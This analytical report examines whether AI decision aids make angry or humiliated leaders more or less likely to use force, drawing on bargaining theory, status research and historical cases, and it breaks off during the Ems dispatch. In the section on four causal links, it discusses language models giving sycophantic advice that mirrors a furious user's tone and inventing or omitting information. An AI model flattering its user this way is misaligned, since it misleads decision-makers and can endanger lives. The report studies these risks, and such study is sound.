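# Whether AI Decision Support Dampens or Amplifies Emotionally Driven Escalation in Crises

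## What the question asks

Leaders in confrontations between states sometimes use force out of anger, fear or humiliation when they would otherwise have held back. Governments and armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence that summarizes events for decision-makers, lays out options and recommends some of them. The question is whether advice from these systems makes an angry, frightened or humiliated leader more or less likely to use force.

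In an invented case, a missile from a neighboring state sinks a patrol ship and kills thirty-one sailors. That evening, the neighbor's state television plays footage of the sinking to a comic song. The president of the attacked country has until morning to respond. Before meeting her ministers, she opens the AI assistant that her defense staff use for planning. She types that "these people murdered our sailors and are laughing at us" and asks for options that will "make them regret it." Within seconds, the assistant lists five options, including a demand for an apology and compensation, delivered through a third country, and a strike on the port that launched the missile. Her choice may depend on the order of the list, the wording of each option, and how much her own message shaped both.

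### Crisis and escalation

The president is in a crisis as political scientists define the term. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset of confrontations, Brecher and Wilkenfeld set three conditions: a state's top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, know that their time to respond is limited, and see a high probability of military hostilities. Because all three conditions depend on perception, the same sinking could be a crisis for one government and a grim incident for another.

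Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph by Forrest Morgan and four co-authors for the US Air Force, adds that the step must cross a threshold that at least one party considers significant. Thresholds are subjective. A strike on the port would cross one for both sides, but sending a second patrol ship into the same waters might cross one only for the neighbor, and the president might never notice that it had.

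Analysts often picture escalation as a ladder, a ranked list of actions that runs from protest to nuclear war. In *Back to the Brink*, a study by the Hague research institute HCSS, each rung marks a new threshold. The ladder makes escalation easier to measure, since a researcher can number the rungs and add up a score. But Morgan and his co-authors at RAND warn against taking it too seriously. They point out that nobody climbs a ladder by accident, while states do escalate without meaning to, and they prefer the image of crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcomes at the bottom. They also doubt that anyone can rank unlike acts, and ask whether trying to kill a nation's leader is more or less provocative than gravely insulting its religion. That doubt matters for the study of humiliation, because a ladder built from military moves leaves out insults such as the comic song.

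Provocation does not lead to war by itself. Leaders usually decide how to respond, and advice can influence that decision. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that American leaders held off on retaliating when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. In January 2024 a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and no war between Washington and Tehran followed.

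### Calculation, emotion and accident

Leaders can escalate out of calculation, expecting the step to leave them better off, either because it improves their military position or because it signals that worse will follow. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of crippling the British war economy. The United States bombed North Vietnam with gradually rising force from 1965 to 1967, largely to persuade Hanoi that the damage would keep growing if it continued the war. Such escalation is calculated even when the calculation is poor, as the American one was.

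Emotionally driven escalation, as this report uses the term, is escalation that a leader would not have chosen without anger, fear, humiliation or a wish for revenge. It has little place in standard accounts of escalation. RAND lists a desire to inflict damage for its own sake among the less common motives, citing Iraq's decision to pump Kuwaiti oil into the Persian Gulf in the last days of the 1991 war. That category covers pure spite but leaves out what is probably the more common case, a leader who wants to win and whose anger makes them careless about the consequences.

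Escalation can also come from accident, which here covers every step that no leader meant as escalation. The act itself may be a mistake, as when a small force of German bombers hit London in error on August 24, 1940. Leaders may also intend an act but not its effect. When United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent its army in, and two more years of attrition followed. A good advisor might have flagged the risk, but through better knowledge of China rather than by calming anyone's temper.

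Real episodes mix these sources. The Royal Air Force retaliated for the mistaken raid on London by bombing Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities. The sequence of events does not show how much of the retaliation was anger and how much was policy.

This difficulty is general, because calling a step emotional is a claim about what the leader would have done in another mood, which nobody can observe. Asking the leader does not help much, since angry leaders also give strategic reasons. The president may tell her ministers that the neighbor will sink another ship if she lets this sinking pass. That may be true, but she may also believe it tonight because she is furious. Revenge and deterrence are both reasons for the same strike, and leaders justify it in nearly the same words either way. A leader who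 wants a reputation for hitting back can have both motives at once. HCSS describes a related drift, in which not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has started, and an observer could attribute that to either pride or prudence.

Leaders can also seem driven by anger when they aren't. A calm leader may act enraged to make a threat believable. Another may feel little emotion but order a strike as a calculated response to voters' rage. Emotion doesn't always push toward force either, since a frightened leader may back down. Historians can therefore show that a leader was angry and that escalation followed, but they can rarely show that the anger caused it. Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers can provoke a random selection of participants, leave the others alone and compare their choices.

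### What an AI advisor is

A decision aid is any system that gives a decision-maker information, forecasts, options or recommendations but does not itself decide. The idea long predates current AI. Armed forces use such systems for tasks ranging from recommendations on strategy to the transport of weapons, according to *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that newer systems combine sources such as satellite images, sensor data and social media feeds to produce analyses, recommendations and predictions.

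An AI advisor is a decision aid built on machine learning, and most of the current debate concerns one kind, the large language model. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, defines it as a model that generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from patterns learned in large datasets. Developers then commonly train the model further on human feedback to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. Both steps matter here because the model learns from human writing, a good deal of it angry, and people do not always prefer the answers they need.

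*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives a realistic example of AI decision support, in which a staff officer at the US military's European headquarters gives a model data about Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, describes a more ambitious set of models, in which one maps possible escalation, another estimates how the adversary sees events, and another looks for ways to end the conflict. In both cases a person still decides what to do. Weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision raise different problems and fall outside the question.

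Much of the research uses wargames, which GAO, the US government's auditor, describes as representations of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. The players may be officers or students, and in recent work they are often language models. RAND undertook its escalation study after a 2004 Air Force wargame with human players escalated out of control, surprising both the players and the controllers.

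The question is practical now because armed forces openly want these tools. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and would keep it subordinate to human authority. The retired general Jack Shanahan quotes this testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Cotton's successor, Correll, likewise says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that AI will not replace humans for key decisions but can give leaders decision-support and wargaming tools. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five recognized nuclear powers, found that all of them see value in AI for decision support and all stress human oversight, though they may not mean the same thing by it. By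 July 2026 those five, along with India and Pakistan, had issued statements in favor of human control over nuclear weapons, but no agreed rules covered how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). Outside the nuclear field, the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, according to an interview in the defense outlet War on the Rocks. Pledges of human control keep the decision with a person, but they don't settle how AI advice should be used when that person may be furious.

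### Four links from anger to war

Between the president's anger and the neighbor's next move lie four links, and researchers can test each of them separately.

One part of the question is whether a model's advice is hawkish, meaning that it leans toward force, when no angry user is involved. A researcher can test this by describing the sinking in neutral words, asking for a recommendation and scoring the answer. Elbaum and Panter use a scale, borrowed from an earlier experiment, on which opening peace talks scores minus 2 and a nuclear attack scores 60. Some results that look alarming come from a different task, in which the model plays a leader instead of advising one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models that played the leaders of rival states used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of 21 simulated crises, by the count in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated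 war scenarios* (2026). Calling advice hawkish also requires a standard of comparison, and the obvious one is what experienced human advisors would recommend on the same facts.

The second link is whether a leader's anger changes the advice when the facts stay the same. It could do so through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, or through the wording of the request. A president who asks how to make the neighbor regret it has already ruled out most of the quiet options. Wording can affect a model's choices. When Elbaum and Panter told a small model to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. But that was an instruction, and a furious message may carry only a tone. If tone alone is enough to change the advice, the president would receive advice shaped by her own anger but presented as analysis.

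The third link is whether the advice changes what the leader feels and what she chooses. These effects can differ, since she may grow calmer as she reads and still order the strike because the plan now looks workable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would strengthen this link whether the advice favors restraint or aggression. The ICRC notes that this bias is particularly pronounced under pressure. Anger might weaken the link if the leader skims past the other options to find the one she wanted.

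The question also covers the format and speed of AI advice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses. Such a menu can offer more or fewer options than a leader would have thought of alone. Militaries expect faster planning to be one of AI's main benefits, but Elbaum and Panter observe that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow down until calmer judgment prevails. They also count a model's lack of emotion as a possible weakness, because leaders in a crisis need to imagine themselves in their opponents' position.

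The last link is the adversary's reaction. If the neighbor doesn't know about the assistant, it reacts only to what the president does, but if it knows, it may read the same strike differently, perhaps as a cold plan rather than an outburst that might pass. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilizing. CNAS stresses that leaders on both sides must find ways to hold back without losing face, so an option that soothes the president's anger may still humiliate the neighbor and provoke further escalation.

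A strong result about one link in the chain between a model's advice and a leader's decision leaves the overall effect mostly unsettled. A hawkish model does no harm if leaders ignore it, while a mild model may do a great deal of harm if its advice starts to reflect its user's rage.

### The comparison that would settle it

The decisive test would compare how the same kind of leader handles the same crisis with an AI advisor, with human advisors, and with no advisor. Comparing AI advice with no advice would show whether the AI improves on the leader's unaided judgment. The comparison with human advisors matters more for policy, because presidents rarely decide alone, and aides can also flatter, panic or want revenge.

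Each condition also needs both calm and angry leaders. Otherwise the test cannot distinguish an advisor that dampens the effect of anger from one that discourages or encourages force in everyone. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference.

| Advice | Calm leaders who strike, of 100 | Angry leaders who strike, of 100 | Strikes that anger adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Human advisors | 15 | 35 | 20 |
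| AI advisor A | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| AI advisor B | 30 | 35 | 5 |

A study that tested only angry leaders would find the human advisors and both machines equally good, since each reduces the number of strikes from 50 to 35. But Advisor A reduces strikes by calm and angry leaders alike, so anger has as much effect as it did without advice. Advisor B almost cancels the effect of anger, but it makes calm leaders strike more often than they would alone. Anyone who simply wants fewer strikes should therefore prefer A, even though B dampens the effect of anger more, because A does as well as B with angry leaders and far better with calm ones.

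Researchers can't run this test on heads of state, because crises are rare, no two are alike, and no government will let a researcher randomly assign advisors to presidents. They instead study officials and officers in wargames, members of the public who read a scenario on a screen, and models that play the leaders. Each substitute lacks something present in a real crisis, most obviously real losses, such as a sunk ship. Almost no study follows the whole path from a leader's emotion through a machine's advice to escalation, so most of the evidence covers only one or two steps.

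## Theory: war as a failure of rational bargaining

It is hard to say what anger adds to a crisis without some idea of what calm leaders would do. Political scientists usually take that benchmark from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that because war costs both sides, two governments that can roughly foresee its outcome should gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Wars still recur, so he asked what stops governments from reaching such a settlement. He thought irrationality mattered, but he set it aside because nobody could say how much it mattered until someone had worked out what rational leaders would do.

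Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that the resulting theory has displaced an older view, in which war is a way to win something worth its price, from widely used textbooks. (The textbook they cite is one that Lake co-wrote.)

### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as the waters where the patrol ship went down. A's share is x, between 0 and 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

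A prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, is more than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers a settlement to war if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between these two limits to war. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of fighting.

Suppose p is 0.6, cA is 0.1 and cB is 0.15. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrations, not estimates.) A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.25, so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off than fighting. If A were stronger, the range would move up but stay just as wide, and A would get more. In this theory, as Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement and not how likely war is.

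The costs in the model are relative to the stakes, so a state that cares a great deal about the waters has a low cost even if it expects heavy losses. Such a state has high resolve, meaning it will bear a lot to get its way.

Fearon identified three reasons rational leaders could fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range. They may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. They may be unable to commit to a deal that both would like. Or the stakes may be indivisible, so that no available division falls inside the range. He thought this third explanation was logically sound but rarely applied, since governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues.

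### Private information and the reasons to bluff

Suppose p is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 0.1, but B's cost, which reflects how much it dreads a war, is either 0.05 or 0.25, and only B knows which. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. A low-cost B will concede up to 0.65 rather than fight, and a high-cost B up to 0.85.

A can demand 0.65, which B accepts whether its cost of fighting is high or low, or 0.85, which B accepts only if its cost is high. If B refuses, the two sides fight and A gets 0.5. Let q be the probability that B's cost is high. Demanding 0.85 is then worth 0.85q + 0.5(1 − q) to A, which is more than 0.65 whenever q is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. When q is just above that point, a calm and rational A will make a demand that has about a 57 percent chance of starting a war.

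An advisor changes this game by changing what A believes.

| True chance that B's cost is high | What A believes | A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 40% | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | B's actual cost | 0.65 or 0.85, to match | 0% | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 80% | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0% | 0.65 |

An advisor that identifies B's actual cost removes the risk of war, because A then asks for exactly what B will concede. An advisor that gives 0.6 when the correct figure is 0.2 leads A to make a demand that fails four times in five. With the right estimate, A would have asked for 0.65 and avoided war. If the advisor makes the opposite mistake, A gives up some of the waters but no lives are lost. The errors that raise the risk of war are therefore those that make the adversary look softer than it is. Elbaum and Panter warn that language models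 invent and omit information, and that this could destabilize diplomatic bargaining. Omitting a sign of B's determination would be enough to produce the result in the third row.

The table also shows that correcting a mistaken estimate can make war more likely. If A wrongly puts the probability at 0.2, it makes the safe demand. If an advisor corrects the estimate to the true 0.6, A makes the riskier demand and the chance of war rises from zero to 40 percent. The more accurate estimate raises A's average payoff, but only knowing which type of B it faces removes the need to gamble. Most real intelligence improves the estimate without identifying B's type.

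If B could reduce A's demand just by saying that it will fight, a high-cost B would say so too. Fearon proved that in this game costless talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not pick its demands at random. He saw the same problem in July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

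Leaders can make a threat believable by doing something a bluffer would hesitate to do, such as mobilizing troops or staking their reputation at home. But these signals work partly because they create a real danger of war.

This limits what an AI advisor can learn. Feeding it every speech and broadcast by the neighbor's leaders adds little, since those leaders would talk tough in any case. It would have to find evidence that is hard to fake, and a government that knows what its rival's software looks for has a reason to stage that evidence. The neighbor also has reasons to hide the truth. In the example, a high-cost B concedes 0.85 if A has identified it, but might otherwise have conceded only 0.65. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how good the Japanese army was. Russian leaders would not have believed Japan if it had said its army was strong, and explaining how it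 planned to win might have ruined the plan.

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if wars result from information the other side lacks, why a particular crisis ended in war is as hard to explain as the result of a coin toss. An AI advisor inside one government has access to that government's secrets but has to estimate the adversary's. It may still be good at ranking crises by danger, but a confident forecast that a particular adversary will back down in a particular crisis deserves suspicion.

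### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Leaders can also disagree about p. In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many splits would give both players more. If both are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give both that much.

With the costs from the first example, the bargaining range disappears once A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than 0.25. If both governments use advisors that flatter them, modest biases can add up to more than that. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.6 and each advisor's estimate is off by 0.15 in its user's favor. A then puts its chances at 0.75 and holds out for at least 0.65, while B puts A's chances at 0.45 and will concede at most 0.60. No settlement is acceptable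 to both, so war can follow even if neither leader is angry.

Agreement matters more here than accuracy. If both sides believed the same wrong number, a bargaining range would still exist, though it would unfairly favor one of them. A shared advisor might therefore prevent some wars, as long as both governments trusted it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows why each government would rather have the advisor to itself. In one of the paper's games, two players search for a treasure hidden in one of two places. Without advice, each expects half of it. A player who alone learns the location expects three quarters, but if both learn it, each expects only half. The game does not include the costs of fighting, however, which both sides in a crisis could avoid by sharing an estimate.

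### Commitment problems

Better information does not help two states that already understand each other perfectly but cannot trust a deal to last. Fearon's main example is preventive war. If state A is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and no court can enforce a promise that it won't. State B may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to invade.

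Fearon thought this helps explain why Germany ran such risks in 1914. Russia was gaining strength, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans was not worth proposing because it could not have been enforced. He did not think the preventive motive caused the war by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) put this mechanism at the center of the theory. In Powell's model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize. If A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ and both states care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 is enough, because Δ(1 − d) is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and d is only 0.2. The shift must be large and fast relative to the destruction war causes.

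Powell argued that the same condition applies to cases that look different. When striking first is a big advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives that advantage to its rival, and this is a sudden shift in power. He treated indivisible stakes as a commitment problem too. Two states that cannot split a holy site could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. They don't, because the loser could refuse to hand over the site.

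He also thought explanations based on information gave a strange account of some wars. In long civil wars, the two sides usually know each other well after a few years and keep fighting anyway. In the 1930s, Britain made growing concessions to Hitler while unsure what would satisfy him. War became more likely as Britain learned that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's aims in the East that "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

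An excellent advisor in London might therefore have led Britain to decide to fight sooner. One in Berlin might have delayed the war, since Powell doubts that Hitler would have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known Britain would stand firm. But Powell concludes that Hitler was ready to fight Britain eventually, so the advice would have changed the date of the war but perhaps little else.

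AI can play a part in this mechanism even when no one asks it for advice. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* treats information as a component of military power, and so of a state's ability to bargain, and expects algorithms to help states spot windows of opportunity. A rival may then see its own window closing. In 2018 Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* described a RAND working group's concern that faster intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar point about future AI in general: if rivals believe that American systems will drastically shift the balance of power, they may take extreme preventive action, whether or not they are right. It proposes that the United States demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival,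 but a rising state finds it hard to make such a promise credible.

This argument may not apply well to a planning assistant. Powell's condition requires a shift in power that is both large and rapid, and software that drafts options for a defense staff may produce a shift that is neither. Speed is a more plausible worry. If AI planning lets one side strike effectively within minutes of deciding to, the advantage of striking first grows and fewer settlements are stable. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, but he expected them to make bluffing and miscalculation more dangerous by leaving less room for error. Horowitz (2026) notes in the *Texas National Security Review* that AI could also have the opposite effect, because leaders who recognize its risks may become more careful about where they use it.

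Powell's last variation concerns the leader rather than the state. A president who is more likely to stay in office after a victorious war may prefer war to a settlement that would leave the country richer, and an accurate report on the neighbor's resolve would not change her mind.

### Same facts, different conclusions

The theory relies on a demanding idea of rationality. Fearon assumed that two truly rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of who would win, so they could disagree only if one knew something the other didn't. Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, restates his objection from 2000 that thoughtful, dispassionate experts routinely disagree about what will happen even when they have identical evidence.

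Kirshner gives two reasons. First, the odds of a war can't be calculated like the odds of rolling a five with two dice (one in nine), because nobody knows the full set of possibilities. Second, leaders hold different theories of world politics, so the same troop movement may look like preparation for an attack to one and like a bluff to another. In his reading of the 1930s, for example, Neville Chamberlain kept trying to appease Germany long after the policy's failure should have been obvious. If so, more reports on German intentions would have helped him little.

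Fearon anticipated part of this. He accepted that analysts might draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complex, but he called this bounded rationality and left it outside the strict theory. He suspected that bounded rationality might explain disagreements about relative power better than secret information does. If secret information were the main cause, he reasoned, leaders who met unexpected firmness should have lowered their estimates of their own chances in a war, and he knew of no clear case in which one had.

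Other defenders have tried to keep more of the theory. Some formal theorists doubt that rational states could fight out of shared optimism, since each side's willingness to fight should make the other less confident. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the models behind this argument cannot represent crisis bargaining in general. Lake and Wan point to newer models that allow for flawed decision-making, and to research that explains apparently irrational wars by the incentives of particular leaders and their advisers.

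Kirshner seems to be right about how leaders disagree, and Fearon's own remark about the missing evidence supports him. Two estimates that are too far apart still leave no room for a deal, whatever the reason for the gap, but the remedy depends on that reason. Disclosure helps if the two sides have different private information, but if they hold different theories, more facts from an advisor may leave both surer of what they already thought. The advisor would do more good by showing how the evidence looks under a rival theory, including the other side's.

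### Anger inside the model

One way anger can affect the calculation is by distorting beliefs, as when a furious leader overrates her army or underrates the neighbor's resolve. Fearon listed emotional commitments among the causes of bad military estimates, but not among the rational causes. An accurate advisor could correct such an estimate if the leader listened.

Anger can also change what a leader wants. Fearon's result holds unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, and a leader who wants revenge gets something from the fight itself. In the first example, A expects 0.5 from war and B will concede at most 0.75. If striking back is worth an extra 0.3 to A's president, war is worth 0.8 to her, which is more than B will ever offer. No bargaining range remains, and she may choose to attack even if she estimates every probability correctly.

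Information cannot restore a bargain in that case, but a different offer might. If a public apology is worth 0.1 to her, she will accept the apology and a 0.7 share of the waters. B will agree only if apologizing lowers its payoff by less than 0.05, and the humiliation of conceding can lower it by far more.

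## Status and humiliation: theory and the historical record

A government may give up a stretch of water after quiet talks but go to war rather than give up the same stretch with an enemy fleet offshore and cameras running. The two cases differ in how the government will look afterward, which the basic bargaining model leaves out.

Status is a state's or leader's standing in the eyes of others. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) tie it to deference, meaning that lower-ranked states give way to a high-status state and everyone expects them to. Reputation is a belief about how a state tends to behave, based on its past actions. The reputation that matters most for war is one for not backing down. The president whose patrol ship sank could worry that doing nothing would damage her reputation and lead the neighbor to try again, or that it would lower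 her country's status.

Humiliation is a loss of standing that the victim sees as undeserved and as inflicted by someone. Publicity makes it worse. Dafoe and colleagues, citing the game theorist Barry O'Neill, write that a humiliation generally does much less damage when witnesses don't know that others saw it too. People who see a comic song on state television know that others have seen it.

### What humiliated leaders want

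An insult leads to force most directly by making its target angry at the offender. Todd Hall's *On Provocation* describes the outrage after a provocation as strong but temporary pressure to retaliate quickly. If that is right, a delay of a few days may prevent a strike that no argument could have prevented on the first night.

Revenge can last longer, because it is a goal that a leader can pursue calmly. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about threats, wrote that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly and is useful only for changing someone's behavior. Pauly and McDermott call this psychologically naive in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). People often enjoy hurting those who have hurt them, and almost everyone who commits violence believes the victim deserved it.

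Status depends on what many observers expect, so a leader who mainly wants to restore lost status has to change those expectations. Dafoe and colleagues note that this may take something as dramatic as a military victory over a higher-ranked state. The target doesn't have to be the state that gave the offense. Barnhart (2017), in *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, argues that public humiliation makes states more likely to reassert their status. In earlier work on the European conquest of Africa, reviewed for the scholarly forum ISSF, she argues that humiliated states would rather take revenge on whoever humiliated them, but that those too weak to do so take territory from someone else. She uses this to explain French expansion in Africa after the defeat of 1871, when France could not beat Germany but could still act like a great power in Tunisia.

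An advisor that looks only at the quarrel between the president and her neighbor might correctly report that she had been deterred from attacking the port, but it would miss that she was now more likely to pick a fight with a weaker country on another border.

### The price of conceding in public

The bargaining model can account for humiliation with one extra term. The numbers here are again illustrative, and nobody has measured this term for a real government.

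Suppose that if B concedes under an open threat, it loses h on top of the share it gives up. The most that B will concede then falls from p + cB to p + cB − h. The least that A will accept is still p − cA, so the bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB − h and disappears once h exceeds cA + cB.

With the numbers from the first bargaining example (p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15), the results are as follows.

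| How B concedes | h | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without humiliation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| In public, under an open threat | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | None |
| In a face-saving form | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.65 |

The prize, the military odds and the costs of fighting are the same in every row. Only the form of the concession differs, yet it determines whether any settlement exists. For instance, a third country might propose the terms so that B appears to be obliging a friend. Secrecy can also make a concession easier to accept. In 1962 Kennedy agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey on condition that Moscow kept the promise quiet, which spared him a public concession.

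An advisor that doesn't account for h will recommend demands that fail. It would put B's limit at 0.75 and might suggest asking for 0.70 to leave a margin for error. At h = 0.1, B refuses this, although both sides would have preferred 0.60 to war. At h = 0.3, B refuses every demand that A would find worth making, so the useful advice is to drop the public ultimatum. The advisor will probably interpret the refusal as a bluff and recommend more pressure, which raises h further if it is public.

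Masterson (2022), in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, similarly argues that humiliation shrinks the bargaining range by changing preferences, and tests this argument with experiments.

Two complications make h hard to use. First, B's leaders know how much a retreat would shame them and A does not, so B's leaders have reason to exaggerate it. "Our people would never forgive us" may be true, or it may be an attempt to get better terms. Second, losing a war is humiliating too, so h should count only the extra shame of giving in without a fight, which might be close to zero for some governments.

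Status can also make fighting more attractive, just as revenge can. If going to war gains A status worth g, the minimum A will accept rises to p − cA + g, and the bargaining range disappears once g and h together exceed cA + cB. In the face-saving case above, a g of just over 0.15 is enough to rule out a settlement.

### What the statistics can show

There is some evidence that g is above zero. Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) measures a state's status by the diplomats other countries send it, giving more weight to those from important capitals. A state has a status deficit when its status is lower than its military and economic power would lead it to expect. Because most governments compare themselves with neighbors and rivals rather than the whole world, Renshon also sorts states into communities and measures the deficit within each one.

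Renshon used diplomatic records going back to the early nineteenth century and found that states with larger status deficits were more likely to start wars and militarized disputes, which also include threats and shows of force. Starting a conflict was followed by higher status five and ten years later. In Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, a collection of reviews of Renshon's book, Barnhart points out that states gained only moderately more by starting a conflict and winning it than by starting one regardless of the outcome.

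The reviewers questioned some of this. Barnhart notes that dissatisfied states seem to choose fights they can easily win, so part of the apparent reward for starting a conflict may come from winning it. Robert Trager observes that a state counts as dissatisfied when its power is high relative to its status, so the definition may partly explain why such states attack weaker opponents. It is also uncertain whether counting diplomats measures status. Earlier studies of the gap between power and status, which used cruder versions of the same measure, got inconsistent results.

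Even if all the book's findings hold, we can learn little from them about anger. Renshon argues that dissatisfied states fight because it often makes strategic sense, an explanation he presents as an alternative to theories of frustration and rage. A status deficit also builds up over years, so it may help explain why the president's country was quick to take offense, but not how the song affected her that evening.

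Barnhart's work on humiliation starts from particular events that would humiliate a government. In her statistical comparison, great powers that had suffered such an event were more likely to attack weaker states than great powers that had not. But events that humiliate a state usually damage it in other ways too. A lost war, for example, can leave a government with less territory, fewer allies and angry voters, and any of these might push it toward conquest.

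Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey compared American presidents from the South with presidents from elsewhere, because Southern presidents might care more about honor. Psychologists and historians have described a "culture of honor" in the South that expects men to answer insults with force. Dafoe and Caughey used a formal model to predict that leaders who care more about a reputation for resolve would use force more often once a dispute had begun, have longer and deadlier disputes, and win more of them. In the version of the study they published in 2016, disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve American force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

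These differences are large, but they rest on a few dozen presidents, and region may be a proxy for something else. Dafoe and Caughey checked other characteristics of Southern presidencies and found none that seemed to account for the pattern. A harder problem is that they studied disputes that had already started. If foreign governments avoided minor quarrels with presidents they thought touchy, the disputes that remained would have been more serious from the beginning. The high rate of victory also makes rage a less likely explanation, since leaders who lose their tempers should blunder fairly often, whereas opponents should give way to leaders known for standing firm.

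Richard Ned Lebow's *Data set and findings* (2012) covers all wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power. According to a Carnegie Council review, there were 94 such wars, and Lebow found security to be a motive in 19 of them, standing in 62 and revenge in another 11. In *Why Nations Fight*, Lebow concludes from this that "spirit," his word for the drive for esteem, is the main cause of war across the centuries.

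The count depends on inferring leaders' motives from the historical record, and reasonable readers disagree about them. One historian might classify a war to keep a place among the great powers as a war for standing, while another might classify it as a war for security. Great and rising powers are also the states most likely to compete for rank, so the figure may not apply to smaller ones. And because the data contain only wars, they can't show that concern for standing makes war more likely. Leaders may have cared just as much about standing in the crises they settled without war.

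Lebow's category of standing includes wars fought out of ambition as well as wars fought over insults. A king who invades a neighbor for glory is seeking status, but nobody has insulted him and he may be calm. Revenge is much closer to emotionally driven escalation, and it accounts for 11 of the 94 wars, or about an eighth.

### The Ems dispatch

The outbreak of the Franco-Prussian War is easier to examine closely, because almost everything that mattered happened within two weeks. The rivalry was older. Wawro (2003) begins his account of the war's causes on July 3, 1866, when Prussia crushed the Austrian army and began to displace France as the leading power on the continent.

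In early July 1870, Paris learned that Prince Leopold, a relative of King William of Prussia, was a candidate for the vacant Spanish throne. France threatened war, and it won on the original issue when Leopold's father withdrew the candidacy on July 12.

The French foreign minister, the duc de Gramont, wanted more, and told his ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, to get William's promise never to allow the candidacy again. This would have added little to French security, since a later king could ignore the promise, but it would have turned a quiet withdrawal into a visible Prussian retreat. In the model's terms, Gramont was asking for almost no additional x but much more h.

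William refused on July 13 at the spa town of Ems, and later sent an aide to tell Benedetti that he had nothing further to say. William's staff telegraphed an account to the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck, who shortened it and gave it to the press. The shortened version made his firm but polite refusal read like a snub.

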